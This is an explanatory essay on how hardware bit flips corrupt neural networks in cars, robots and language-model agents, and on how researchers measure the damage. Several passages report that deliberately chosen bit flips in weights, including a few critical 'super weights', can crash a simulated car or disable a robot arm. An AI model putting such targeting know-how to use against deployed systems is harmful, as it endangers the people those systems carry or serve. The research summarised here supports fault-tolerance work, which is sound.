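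Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), as does multiplying infinity by zero, and any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. A NaN can spread through the following layers and make the entire output useless, but software can easily test for it.

A wrong weight affects every inference (every run of the network on a new input), while a wrong intermediate value normally affects only one. A weight is also used in more calculations within each image. Most image networks use convolution, in which a layer slides a small grid of weights, for example 3 by 3, across the whole image. If this produces a map of 100 by 100 values, each weight contributes to nearly all 10,000 of them. An intermediate value contributes to only nine values in each map, those calculated while the grid covers it.

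### How often random flips matter

Li and colleagues modelled their simulated chip on Eyeriss, a research accelerator for neural networks. They ran four image classifiers on it in six number formats and injected 3,000 random faults into each hardware component, one per run. A fault counted as a silent corruption if it changed the network's top-ranked answer.

Rahman, Laskar and Li (2024), in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*, tested 30 classifiers on pictures of everyday objects and traffic signs. They flipped one random bit in the output of a random layer, with 3,000 faults per test.

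In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) studied object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in an image. They injected 50,000 random bit flips, testing weights and intermediate values separately. They counted an image as corrupted if the flip changed the number of missed objects or of "ghosts", detections of objects that aren't there.

| Study | Location of the flips | Share that changed the output |
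|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Registers and buffers of a simulated chip running AlexNet or NiN | 0.3–1.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Layer outputs of 30 classifiers | 0.6–3.9% |
| Qutub and colleagues | Intermediate values of object detectors | 0.4–1.8% |
| Qutub and colleagues | Weights of object detectors | 1.5–4.2% |

The retrospective by Li and colleagues also lists later results for two networks that steer a car, in which only about 0.1% of errors reached the output. The studies don't all measure the same thing. A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector may report 20 objects, so it has more chances to be wrong. A steering network outputs an angle, so its error rate depends on how large a change the researchers count as an error.

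Flips in the top exponent bit caused almost all the harmful weight errors in the detectors that Qutub and colleagues tested. A random flip hits this bit one time in 32, or 3.1% of the time, which is close to the middle of the range they measured for weights. In intermediate values, flips in the three highest exponent bits mattered, and flips in the fraction had no relevant effect. Rahman and colleagues found that the dangerous errors came mainly from bits 24 to 30, which are seven of the eight exponent bits.

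A study that skips the top exponent bit therefore makes a network look much safer than it is. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) skipped it to avoid NaN and infinity, so its accuracy figures leave out the most harmful flip.

Studies agree less about which layers are most sensitive. Li and colleagues found the late layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet most sensitive, while Rahman and colleagues found both the first and the last layers sensitive in their classifiers. Schmedding and colleagues ranked weights by their estimated contribution to accuracy rather than comparing layers by fault injection. In both of their driving networks, the few most important weights were concentrated in the early layers.

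An error in an early layer has more layers in which to spread but also more chances to disappear, and the balance probably depends on the network's design. The sampling method also affects the results. Rahman and colleagues picked a layer at random and then a value within it, so a small layer received as many flips as a large one, whereas a particle is more likely to hit a layer that takes up more memory.

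Weight flips changed the detectors' output about twice as often as flips in intermediate values. Qutub and colleagues mention an earlier study of image classifiers that found a 50-fold difference. The twofold figure probably understates the practical difference, because Qutub and colleagues removed each weight fault after one image, whereas a wrong weight in a car would persist.

### The limits of random sampling

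Even 50,000 flips would cover fewer than one in 3,000 of the 186 million weight bits in OpenPilot's network. Smaller samples also give imprecise rates. Schmedding and colleagues put the margin of error for 1,000 random flips at 3 percentage points, which is larger than most of the rates in these studies. Zhao and colleagues point out that most random tests on a moving car miss the moments when an error would be dangerous.

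Bires and colleagues tested every possible bit flip in the intermediate values of ResNet8, a very small classifier. They covered 9.4 million combinations of value and bit, with 5,000 test images. Flips in the top exponent bit and flips in the first three layers caused the most wrong answers.

They used this complete result to check a cheaper method. For each bit, it divides a layer's values into ranges in which a flip has a similar numerical effect, tests some flips in each range and combines the results:

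failure rate = sum over all ranges of (share of values in the range × failure rate in the range).

Suppose 90% of a layer's values are below 1 and the other 10% are above 2. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the answer 40% of the time for the smaller values and 1% of the time for the larger ones, so the combined rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 1% = 36.1%. The method runs more tests on ranges of values that are common and whose results are hard to predict.

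For ResNet8, the method needed 34,934 bit flips and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 flips and more than seven hours for an earlier sampling method, and its estimates were closer to the complete result. It estimates a rate for each layer and bit position, so it doesn't identify the particular weight that would make a car miss a pedestrian.

### What an average hides

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with ten pedestrians in each, and a network finds all of them. If a bit flip makes it miss one pedestrian in one image, it still finds 9,999 out of 10,000. Its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice in a test report, but the same error could be fatal on the road.

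Researchers usually score object detectors by average precision, which pools the detections from all images. Qutub and colleagues injected bit flips into the intermediate values of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, while it processed street scenes. The average precision changed by less than 0.1%. Yet in 0.7% of the images, the network lost more than 30% of the objects it detected correctly without the flips. If all images contain about the same number of objects, losing a third of the objects in 0.7% of the images removes only about 0.2% of all objects.

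The score can also make a fault look more widespread than it is. In YOLOv3, another detector, single bit flips in the weights cut average precision on street scenes from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only about 3% of the images were affected. Those images had an average of 59 additional ghosts each, and the network's average confidence in its detections rose from 52% to nearly 100%. This put the ghosts at the top of the ranking, where they lowered the score most.

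When the two detectors fail, YOLOv3 reports many objects that aren't there and also misses real ones, while Faster R-CNN misses real objects but almost never reports false ones. A single accuracy figure can't show which of these errors a car would have to handle.

Qutub and colleagues also tested whether ghosts would last long enough to affect driving. They simulated 1,000 permanent faults, each a bit stuck at 1, while YOLOv3 processed 126 frames of video from a car. They counted a ghost as persistent if it covered roughly the same place in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames (half a second). About 3% of the faults in weights produced persistent ghosts, compared with 1.8% of the faults in intermediate values. When the stuck bit was the top exponent bit of a weight, 96% of the faults did, and the ghosts covered more than 81% of the image on average.

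Other software might easily recognise a false detection as an error if it fills most of the image, but a missed pedestrian leaves a list of detected objects that looks ordinary.

### Faults that change more than one bit

Almost all of these studies flip one bit at a time. This is a reasonable model of a particle hitting a memory cell, since most strikes change only one bit, but a poor model of a defective logic circuit. In the simulated GPU faults of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, about half of the wrong values were simply zero, mostly because a fault in the control circuits had prevented a calculation. Only 1% were infinity or NaN. Where bits did flip, the exponent bits flipped least often. But the errors came in large groups, and a fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of a GPU processing block's output.

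Low voltage has a different effect because it can make signals arrive too late. When Xie and colleagues modelled these delays, the highest bits of a sum were wrong most often. A chip adds numbers much as people do on paper, carrying from right to left, so the highest bits are the last to settle.

The rates for single flips therefore don't apply directly to every kind of fault. For a defective logic circuit, they probably overstate how often a value becomes enormous and understate how many values go wrong together. Rahman and colleagues defend the single-bit model by citing studies in which multi-bit errors spread through programs much as single-bit errors do. Those studies support using one flip to represent several wrong bits in the same number, but not thousands of wrong numbers at once.

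### Comparison with ordinary mistakes

Neural networks also make mistakes on healthy hardware. The classifiers that Rahman and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, misclassified 20% to 30% of the images. This raises the question of whether rare hardware errors matter by comparison.

Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware Faults*, argued that hardware faults cause a different kind of mistake from a network's ordinary errors. A fault-free network tends to confuse similar things, such as a bus and a taxi, and a car would brake for either. With injected faults, the networks mistook a man for a mushroom and a baby for a snail. The researchers sorted image categories by how a driverless car should respond to them, and called a mistake safety-critical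 if it would probably lead to the wrong response.

In the larger 2024 study, an average of 26% of the ImageNet mistakes caused by bit flips were safety-critical, compared with 6% to 8% of ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, the average for bit flips was 37%, about 2.3 times the share among ordinary mistakes. Mistakes caused by flips remained much more likely than ordinary ones to be safety-critical under two other groupings of the ImageNet categories.

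These percentages are shares of mistakes and don't measure how often dangerous mistakes happen. ResNet50, one of the ImageNet classifiers, gets about 25% of images wrong on healthy hardware. If 7% of those mistakes are safety-critical, they affect about 1.8% of all images. A random bit flip changes ResNet50's answer 1.7% of the time. If 26% of those changes are safety-critical, a new flip for every image would cause dangerous errors in 0.4% of images. Ordinary mistakes would still cause about four times as many dangerous errors, and real flips are far rarer.

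The case for protecting the hardware therefore rests partly on how the mistakes occur, not on how many there are. Engineers can find ordinary mistakes by testing the network before they sell the car, but they can't know in advance which weight a particle will hit. A wrong weight can also cause the same mistake in one image after another.

Safety standards also limit hardware failures regardless of how accurate the network is. The earlier estimate for Google's TPU was about 100 FIT for silent corruptions of a network's output. If 26% to 37% of those were safety-critical, as in these classifiers, the rate of dangerous failures would be 26 to 37 FIT, compared with the ASIL D target of under 10. This is a rough estimate because the TPU ran a different type of network, and it assumes that nothing between the network and the wheels corrects the error.

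## From a wrong output to a harmful act

A wrong output does no harm until a machine acts on it, and the control loop can often correct the error before it causes harm. Whether it does depends mainly on how long the error lasts and how much time there is to correct it.

### A car with a third of a second to spare

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards a stationary obstacle 75 metres ahead, and it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

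speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 900 ÷ 14 ≈ 64.3 metres.

This leaves 10.7 metres, which the car covers in 0.36 seconds, so it has to start braking within that time. Its neural network processes ten images a second. If a fault makes the network miss the obstacle, the outcome depends on how long this lasts:

| Time without detecting the obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (one image) | The car stops 7.7 metres short |
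| 0.3 seconds | The car stops 1.7 metres short |
| 0.5 seconds | The car hits the obstacle at 17 mph |
| 1 second | The car hits it at 37 mph |
| Until impact | The car hits it at 67 mph |

The car still stops in time if the error affects only one image, but not if a corrupted weight hides the obstacle in five images in a row. If the obstacle were 150 metres away, the car would have 2.9 seconds to spare and could miss five images without harm.

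The example leaves out some delays that use up part of the 0.36 seconds. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, and software often brakes hard only after it detects an obstacle in several images. However, driving software usually tracks objects from one image to the next, so a car that has already detected the obstacle may keep braking even if it misses the obstacle in one image.

### Random faults in complete driving systems

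Random faults rarely coincide with a moment like this. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration with DriveFI, a fault-injection tool described in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, in simulated traffic. They measured safety as the free distance around the car minus the distance it needs to stop, which is 10.7 metres in the braking example. The car is unsafe once this margin reaches zero.

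In 2,400 simulated motorway drives with DriveAV, Jha and colleagues injected one random fault per drive into the results of the GPU's instructions. About 7% of the faults crashed or froze the software, and 1.9% changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering. None of the faults made the car unsafe. The researchers attribute this partly to the speed of the control loop, since new sensor data replaces wrong values before they have much effect. The software also combines several sensors and smooths its commands, and in most traffic the car has distance to spare.

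The researchers then searched for dangerous combinations of fault and moment. For each camera image, they used a statistical model to predict whether a single wrong output would use up the safety margin, testing 41 types such as full throttle or a missing obstacle. Three city drives with Apollo gave 7,200 images, and so about 295,000 combinations. The model picked out 561 of them. In simulation, 460 of these led to a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of something or left its lane.

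All 460 hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 images. In these images, the car had typically just detected a pedestrian or was starting to brake. The model found no dangerous moments on the one drive where nothing was in the car's path.

In one motorway example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle moves into its lane. This cuts the car's safety margin from 20 metres to 2, a distance it covers in 0.06 seconds. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and braking can no longer prevent a crash.

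The search directly changed outputs such as the throttle command, so it shows when a wrong output would be dangerous, but not how often a bit flip would produce one.

Together, the two experiments may explain why random testing caused no accidents. If 1.9% of faults change a command and 0.9% of moments are critical, about one fault in 5,600 changes a command at a critical moment. In 2,400 random tests, that would happen 0.4 times on average, and only some of the changed commands would be dangerous. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different software and roads, but it means that 2,400 tests without an accident are weak evidence of safety.

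Jha and colleagues also varied how long an error lasted. Single wrong outputs at random moments caused no hazards. When they held Apollo's throttle at its maximum for 20 to 30 images in a row, about three to four seconds in their simulation, the car sometimes became unsafe. In a DriveAV run with the throttle wrong for 30 images, the car gained speed, then braked harder than usual and recovered. The Apollo car that failed after 30 images had too little time to stop.

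### Perception, planning and control

The effect of a brief error also depends on which stage of the loop it hits. Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Silent Data Corruption in Robot Operating System*, using simulated drones. The Robot Operating System is a widely used framework that passes data between a robot's programs. They flew 100 flights for each program, and on each flight they flipped one bit in a processor register used by that program.

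They had first tested the programs separately, with 5,000 runs each. The program that builds a three-dimensional map of obstacles produced the most silent corruptions, but in complete flights its errors had almost no effect. The map divides space into small cubes and marks each as occupied or free. If a bit flip makes one cube in a wall look free, the neighbouring cubes still show the wall.

Flips in the planning and control programs did more damage, even though these programs had produced fewer silent corruptions when tested alone. These flips reduced the success rate by up to 8% and lengthened flights by up to 57%. In an environment with more obstacles, faults cut the success rate by 9.7%. Failed flights include those in which the drone found no route to its destination, so not all were crashes. With 100 flights per program, small differences between programs could be due to chance.

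A planning error can outlast the fault that caused it. The planner produces a list of points for the drone to fly through, and the drone follows them until it plans again. In one flight, a fault in the planning stage sent the drone off course until it came to an obstacle and had to replan, and the flight took about 25% longer as a result. Hsiao and colleagues found larger delays on a slower onboard computer, where the worst flight took 2.8 times as long, and they attribute this to the computer's slower reactions.

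*FaultGene* reports the same order of severity for driving software running on a real embedded computer connected to a simulated road. Bit flips in perception did the least harm, planning errors did more, and control errors did the most. A control error goes almost directly to the steering or brakes, with no later stage to correct it.

The same setup tested missing camera images, caused by delays instead of bit flips. This table shows the share of drives that the car completed successfully:

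| Manoeuvre | 1% of images missing | 5% missing | 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp bend | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The cameras supply ten images a second, so at a 10% loss rate the car misses one image per second on average. Repeatedly losing single images is more harmful than the braking example suggests. Overtaking suffers most because the car has to judge the movement of other vehicles continuously.

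### Errors that persist

In these bit-flip tests, perception errors did little harm partly because later data replaced or outweighed them. This protection fails when a perception network has a corrupted weight, as in the OpenPilot experiments by Zhao and colleagues. They ran 400 one-minute simulations in which the car started at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle. Depending on the simulation, the road then curved, the vehicle ahead slowed or stopped, or a third vehicle cut in. In each run, they changed two carefully chosen bits in the network's weights at a risky moment and left the wrong values in place.

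In 85.5% of the runs, the car crashed. It never crashed in the runs without bit flips. The type of crash depended on what the researchers had chosen the bits to do:

| Intended effect of the flips | Hit the vehicle ahead | Side collision | Average time to first hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 44% | 0% | 4.7 seconds |
| Steer left | 13% | 85% | 2.2 seconds |
| Steer right | 0% | 88% | 1.3 seconds |

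A hazard here means following too closely or leaving the lane. A steering error would leave the driver little time to take over. Zhao and colleagues add that some faults delayed or suppressed the system's warnings.

A newer version of OpenPilot, with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, was still vulnerable. When part of the experiment was repeated on it, faults in bits chosen to cause acceleration led to a collision with the vehicle ahead in 27.5% of runs.

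These percentages are for deliberately chosen bits, which accidental flips are far less likely to hit. The random pairs caused no collisions in the same simulator, but that comparison is weaker than it looks because all of those flips were in sign bits, which are less dangerous than the top exponent bit. Schmedding and colleagues placed faults randomly in OpenPilot and found that 0.1% of runs ended in an accident, which is probably a better guide to accidental errors.

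Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and chosen bit flips in a simulated robot arm. With 300 random flips in its 8-bit weights, the arm completed 80% of its tasks, compared with 88% without any flips. After three chosen flips, it failed all 50 attempts. The number of chosen flips needed to cause failure depended on the design of the network's last stage. Models that calculate a movement directly or choose it from a fixed list failed after one to five flips, while models that build up a movement through repeated small corrections failed only after about 100 to 300.

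A machine may not recover even after an error ends. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes a mechanical example. The researchers locked one joint of a robot for a set number of steps and then released it. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the robot completed its task, because it had moved into positions far from its usual ones. A long-lasting memory error could have the same effect, though the experiment didn't test one.

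### How reloading changes the failure rate

The effect of persistence is easiest to calculate for chips that check a robot arm's movements for collisions. Shah, Xue and colleagues studied four such designs in *Characterizing and Improving Resilience of Accelerators to Memory Errors in Autonomous Robots*. The robot chooses from 32,768 precomputed short movements. For each one, the chip stores the space the arm would pass through and compares it with the positions of obstacles. If a bit flip deletes part of this stored space, the chip can approve a movement that hits something.

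Some bits matter much more than others. Shah and colleagues measure this with a collision exposure factor, which is the surface area of the space that a flip would delete, counting only the sides where an obstacle could touch it. If a flip deletes one small cube attached to the rest of the space on one side, the other five sides are exposed and the factor is 5. A flip in a bit that describes a large block can delete many cubes at once and has a much higher factor. If other stored shapes still cover the deleted part, the factor is zero.

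The factor is also zero for a flip that adds space. The arm may then avoid a safe movement, but the flip won't cause a collision. In one design, more than 99% of the bits have a factor of zero because they represent empty space. The factor doesn't depend on where the obstacles are, so engineers can calculate it before the robot starts work and decide which bits to protect.

To get a failure rate, Shah and colleagues use

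dangerous failures per billion hours = number of bits × chance that a flip hides a collision × flips per bit per billion hours × N/2.

N is the number of collision checks the chip runs between one load of the data and the next. A flipped bit stays wrong until the next load, and the flip is equally likely at any point in this period, so on average it affects half of the checks. With the paper's value of 3,600 checks, this persistence multiplies the failure rate by 1,800. If the chip loads new data for every check, the multiplier is 1.

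One design loads new data for every check and has about 0.1 dangerous failures per billion hours. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, allows up to 10 at its strictest level and 10,000 at its least strict. Shah and colleagues also modelled a larger version with 256 times as many checking circuits, which keeps its data for 3,600 checks. The formula gives this version about 46,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, too many for even the least strict level. Keeping the data longer contributes more to the increase than adding circuits does.

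Frequently reloading data from main memory takes time and power. The larger version saves most of that time and power, but its stored data needs protection.

### What simulation cannot show

Researchers inject the faults themselves, so these experiments can't show how often such faults occur in service. They also choose the surroundings. None of the six DriveFI scenarios had a vehicle behind the car, so sudden braking for an object that wasn't there could not cause a rear-end collision. Shah and colleagues placed box-shaped obstacles at random, whereas a real workplace has people who move and objects that tend to be in the same places.

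A simulated vehicle also behaves more simply than a real one. DriveFI's model of stopping distance leaves out skidding, weather and the slope of the road. If a wet road limited the car in the braking example to a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it would need 75 metres to stop and would have no time to spare.

Running the software on its real computer removes some of these limits. *FaultGene* lists variations in timing and scheduling among the effects a purely simulated test can miss. A program that normally finishes in time may occasionally finish late, which uses up part of a margin measured in tenths of a second. But the road, the other vehicles and their drivers are still simulated.

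Physical tests are rare. Gao and colleagues ran one on a robot arm, using software to imitate bit flips. The arm completed 14 of 20 tasks with no flips, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips and none of 20 with 100 chosen flips. The difference between 14 and 16 could easily be due to chance. The test confirms that chosen errors can disable a physical robot, but the researchers measured failed tasks, not injuries or damage.

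### How often a fault meets a critical moment

Since experiments can't supply the real accident rate, the best available approach is to multiply estimates for each step. The inputs here are illustrative:

- The computer has 1,000 FIT, or one fault per million hours, which is within the wide range of rates measured for chips.
- 1% of faults can change an action in a dangerous way.
- Each hour of driving contains one critical period of 3.6 seconds, or one thousandth of the time.
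- Nothing detects or corrects the error before it takes effect, except a reload of the data.

The first two inputs give 10⁻⁸ potentially dangerous faults per hour. If the error lasts for one inference, a fault has to occur during the critical period to cause harm, and one in a thousand does. That leaves 10⁻¹¹ harmful faults per hour.

If the error stays in memory until a daily reload, the critical period can come later. A car that drives for many hours between reloads will almost certainly meet one, so nearly every dangerous fault leads to a harmful coincidence, and the rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. For a fleet that drives 500 million hours a year, the results are:

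| How long the error lasts | Harmful coincidences per hour | Fleet total per year |
|---|---|---|
| One inference | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.005 |
| Until a reload every minute | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.05 |
| Until a daily reload | 10⁻⁸ | 5 |

The fleet would have one harmful coincidence every 200 years in the first case and five a year in the last.

The figure of five is slightly too high because some faults occur shortly before a reload. If critical periods come at random, once an hour on average, a taxi that drives 12 hours between reloads will meet one before the next reload after about 92% of dangerous faults, which gives 4.6 coincidences a year. For a private car that reloads its software before every one-hour trip, the share is 37%, which gives 1.8.

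The length of the critical period is the most uncertain input. In the DriveFI search, 0.9% of images were critical, equivalent to 34 seconds per hour, although two of the three drives deliberately included a hazard. Using 34 seconds raises the total for errors that last one inference to about 0.05 a year, but barely changes the total for errors that persist until a daily reload. The risk from a persistent error depends much more on whether a critical period occurs before the reload than on how long that period lasts.

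### Is this too rare to matter?

Even in the worst of these cases, the risk to an individual driver is tiny. Someone who drives 400 hours a year would have one harmful coincidence every 250,000 years on average. Some of these would cause no injury, because another driver brakes or the impact is slow.

A large fleet makes the event likely to happen somewhere, but it doesn't change the risk per hour, and a larger fleet also has more accidents of every other kind. At an average of 30 mph, 500 million hours is 15 billion miles. At the recent US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about 180 deaths over that distance. Five coincidences, not all of them fatal, would be a small part of the total. The objection is therefore reasonable as a claim about overall road safety, at least with these inputs.

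The objection is weaker as a reason to leave the hardware unprotected, especially against errors that persist. Their rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour equals 10 FIT, which by itself misses the ASIL D target. It would also be ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, where a single failure could kill hundreds of people. The rate for errors that last one inference, 10⁻¹¹ per hour, would be far below both limits, so the objection is strong for brief errors.

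A longer-lasting error can also make the accident worse. In the braking example, a car that fails to detect the obstacle for half a second hits it at 17 mph, while one that never detects the obstacle hits it at 67 mph, with 15 times the energy.

The estimate doesn't fit defective chips, whose errors are concentrated in a few cars. Suppose one car in a thousand has a chip that makes one error a day while driving, each lasting a single inference. With the same 1% and 3.6 seconds, these cars alone would add about 0.2 harmful coincidences a year, 40 times the total for brief errors from the original 1,000 FIT. A weak circuit may also fail more often when the processor is hot or busy, as it could be at a crowded junction.

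## Faults in language models and agents

A language-model agent acts by producing text. Other software carries out any part of that text formatted as a command, known as a tool call, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A self-driving car can correct a steering error using the next camera image, but an agent has no comparable way to restore a deleted file.

### How one wrong number changes a text

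A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a symbol. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and in the simplest setting the software picks the one with the highest score. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

The software keeps an attention cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. For every token so far, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer calculates a third list, the query, and compares it with the stored keys. The better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the result.

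As in image networks, a wrong weight persists until the software reloads it, while a wrong intermediate value directly affects only one run. But any keys and values calculated from that value stay in the cache. A flip in the cache itself lasts until the software discards the cache, for example when the conversation ends.

These errors change the text only if they change which token scores highest. Suppose a model is solving a sum, and "+" scores 9.0 while "−" scores 8.2. An error that raises the score of "−" by 0.5 has no effect, but one that raises it by 1 puts the wrong symbol in the text. The model then builds on that symbol, even if the hardware is working correctly again. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a school maths problem, where a fault turned a "+" into a "−" in the second step and the error carried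 through to the final answer.

### How often the answers change

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, mostly into models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They flipped one or two bits in an intermediate value, or two bits in a weight, because error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit there. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per trial in three models and gave them 13 kinds of test. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked closer to the hardware, flipping bits in the registers that a GPU's instructions use.

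| Study | Largest model in the main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 8 billion weights | Scores fell by 2.3% on average and 13.1% at worst |
| Huang and colleagues | 8.5 billion weights | Accuracy fell by up to about 5 percentage points |
| Chai and colleagues | 3.2 billion weights | One flip caused a crash or a changed token in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6% |

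All these figures assume a fault has occurred. Sun and colleagues report drops relative to the normal score, so a model that usually solves 80 of 100 problems would solve about 70 in the worst case.

The rate is much higher in the study by Chai and colleagues because they counted any changed token, even where the change was harmless, and because many of the faults they tested crashed the program. GPU registers also hold memory addresses, and a wrong address often causes a crash. Flipping the lower bits of a register crashed the program in about 17% of runs but changed the text in fewer than 1%, while flipping the top exponent bit changed the text in up to 24%.

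Accuracy can also hide some of the changes, since a fault occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. Sun and colleagues saw scores on one truthfulness test rise after faults in intermediate values.

The number format matters for the same reason as in image networks. Both Sun and Huang found that bfloat16 was the most vulnerable format and half precision the least vulnerable of the floating-point formats. Integer weights were even less vulnerable, and one model kept nearly 100% of its normal score with 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

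The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Huang and colleagues found that faults during the first token of an answer did the most damage in multiple-choice tests, where that token is often the answer itself. In one maths problem, they injected 100 faults at every fourth token. Faults at most positions had almost no effect, but at two positions they made up to 10% of the answers wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable tokens are ones the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation, rather than words like "the". These tokens resemble the few dangerous camera images in the DriveFI search.

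Bit flips in the attention cache lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on average, but the effect varied widely by layer. Accuracy was 82.5% with faults in one layer's cache and 73.3% with faults in the next layer's. The test was multiple-choice, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that relies on the same cache for hours. The cache also grows with the text, which exposes more bits to particle strikes.

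### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an error more text to spread through but also gives the model a chance to correct it. Sun and colleagues tested both effects by having two models solve maths problems with and without written reasoning. When they corrupted an intermediate value during the reasoning, the final answers were almost as accurate as without a fault. The models lost more accuracy when they answered directly.

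Reasoning helped less when a fault changed a weight, which stays wrong while the model checks its work. Scores in these cases were about 10% below normal, though still better than without reasoning.

Some large models are "mixtures of experts", in which a small part called the router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. A bit flip in an unused subnetwork does not affect that token. Huang and colleagues found such a model more robust to wrong weights than an ordinary one. Sun and colleagues found theirs slightly less robust on multiple-choice tests but more robust on longer answers. Both groups consider the router a weak point. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in the router's weights, about 37% of the tests produced at least one different token. But the router contains less than 0.1% of a model's weights, so a random flip rarely hits it.

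### A few weights matter far more than the rest

Some individual weights are so important that a model can't work without them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a few such weights to zero ruined performance in the five models tested. Size alone doesn't identify these weights, because removing the largest weights had no effect in the two models tested this way.

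Flipping the second exponent bit of a weight such as 0.5 has almost the same effect as setting the weight to zero. But if a model has 7 billion weights and ten of them are this important, only one random flip in 700 million hits one of the ten. An average over even millions of random flips would probably miss them. Someone who flips bits deliberately could target these weights.

Damage on this scale is at least easy to notice, because the model stops producing useful text.

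### Garbled text and fluent mistakes

Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers to maths problems into garbled ones, such as endless repetition or meaningless tokens, and "subtly wrong" ones, which read normally but contain a mistake. Faults in weights garbled about 13% of all answers, compared with about 1% for faults in intermediate values. In most of their tests, more than half of the wrong answers were subtly wrong.

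For an agent, garbled text is often safer than a fluent mistake, which can pass as a normal command. A tool can't execute a command it can't parse, and a user who sees a page of repeated words will stop the program.

Suppose a company keeps one database backup for each of the past 365 days and asks an agent to delete those older than 90 days. The agent has to fill in the number of days in the delete command. The token "90" has a score of 12 and the token "9" has a score of 9, but a fault raises the score of "9" to 13, so the agent writes "9". The tool receives a valid command and deletes 356 backups instead of 275.

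The model may detect the mistake at its next step, since the original request is still in its text. In a maths problem it could then correct the error, but here the backups are already gone, unless the tool required confirmation before deleting them. If the company then discovers that a software bug damaged the database three weeks ago, all nine remaining backups contain the damage.

None of the three studies tested tool calls, so nobody knows how often a random fault would produce a command like this. The earlier estimate for Google's TPU, about one silent corruption every four days among 100,000 chips, allows a rough guess. If each corruption changes one token, and one token in a thousand belongs to an irreversible command, a fleet of that size would corrupt one of these commands about every 11 years.

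Defective chips could make corrupted irreversible commands more frequent. If one chip in a thousand is defective, the fleet has 100 defective chips. If each makes one error a day and 2% of the errors change a token, the fleet corrupts an irreversible command about every 500 days. Both estimates leave out wrong tokens earlier in the text that lead to a wrong command later.

Language models also write wrong commands on healthy hardware, almost certainly much more often than they do because of a hardware fault. A log that records only the text would look the same in both cases, so the company in the example would probably blame the model.

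### Silent corruption during training

Reloading the weights removes an error that occurs while a finished model is running, but an error during training can become part of the weights, and then every copy of the model contains it.

Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the model predicts the tokens of some sample text, and the software calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the software calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Large training runs divide this work among thousands of chips and combine their gradients, so a single faulty chip can affect the whole model.

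Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied real defects instead of simulated ones. They used 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors, and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy machine. They measured the error in the gradient as

size of (faulty gradient − correct gradient) ÷ size of correct gradient.

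The worst value on any machine was 5.1%. For this measurement, the researchers copied the correct weights to the faulty machine after every step. When they let the errors accumulate, the weights drifted away from the correct ones, but the loss remained almost identical. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly.

The weights drifted at a similar rate on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly trigger the drift, which the training process then amplifies.

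A model can drift without getting worse. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on reading-comprehension questions. On most of the machines whose errors affected the result, the final model disagreed with the healthy machine's model on about 5% of questions, less than the 6.7% disagreement from training on a healthy machine with the same data in a different order. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped shortly before the end of training, and the final model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. On two other machines, the loss jumped earlier and the model recovered.

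In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated faults and found that only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the model's final loss. Faults in the backward pass were much worse than those in the forward pass, and some raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to 10¹⁹.

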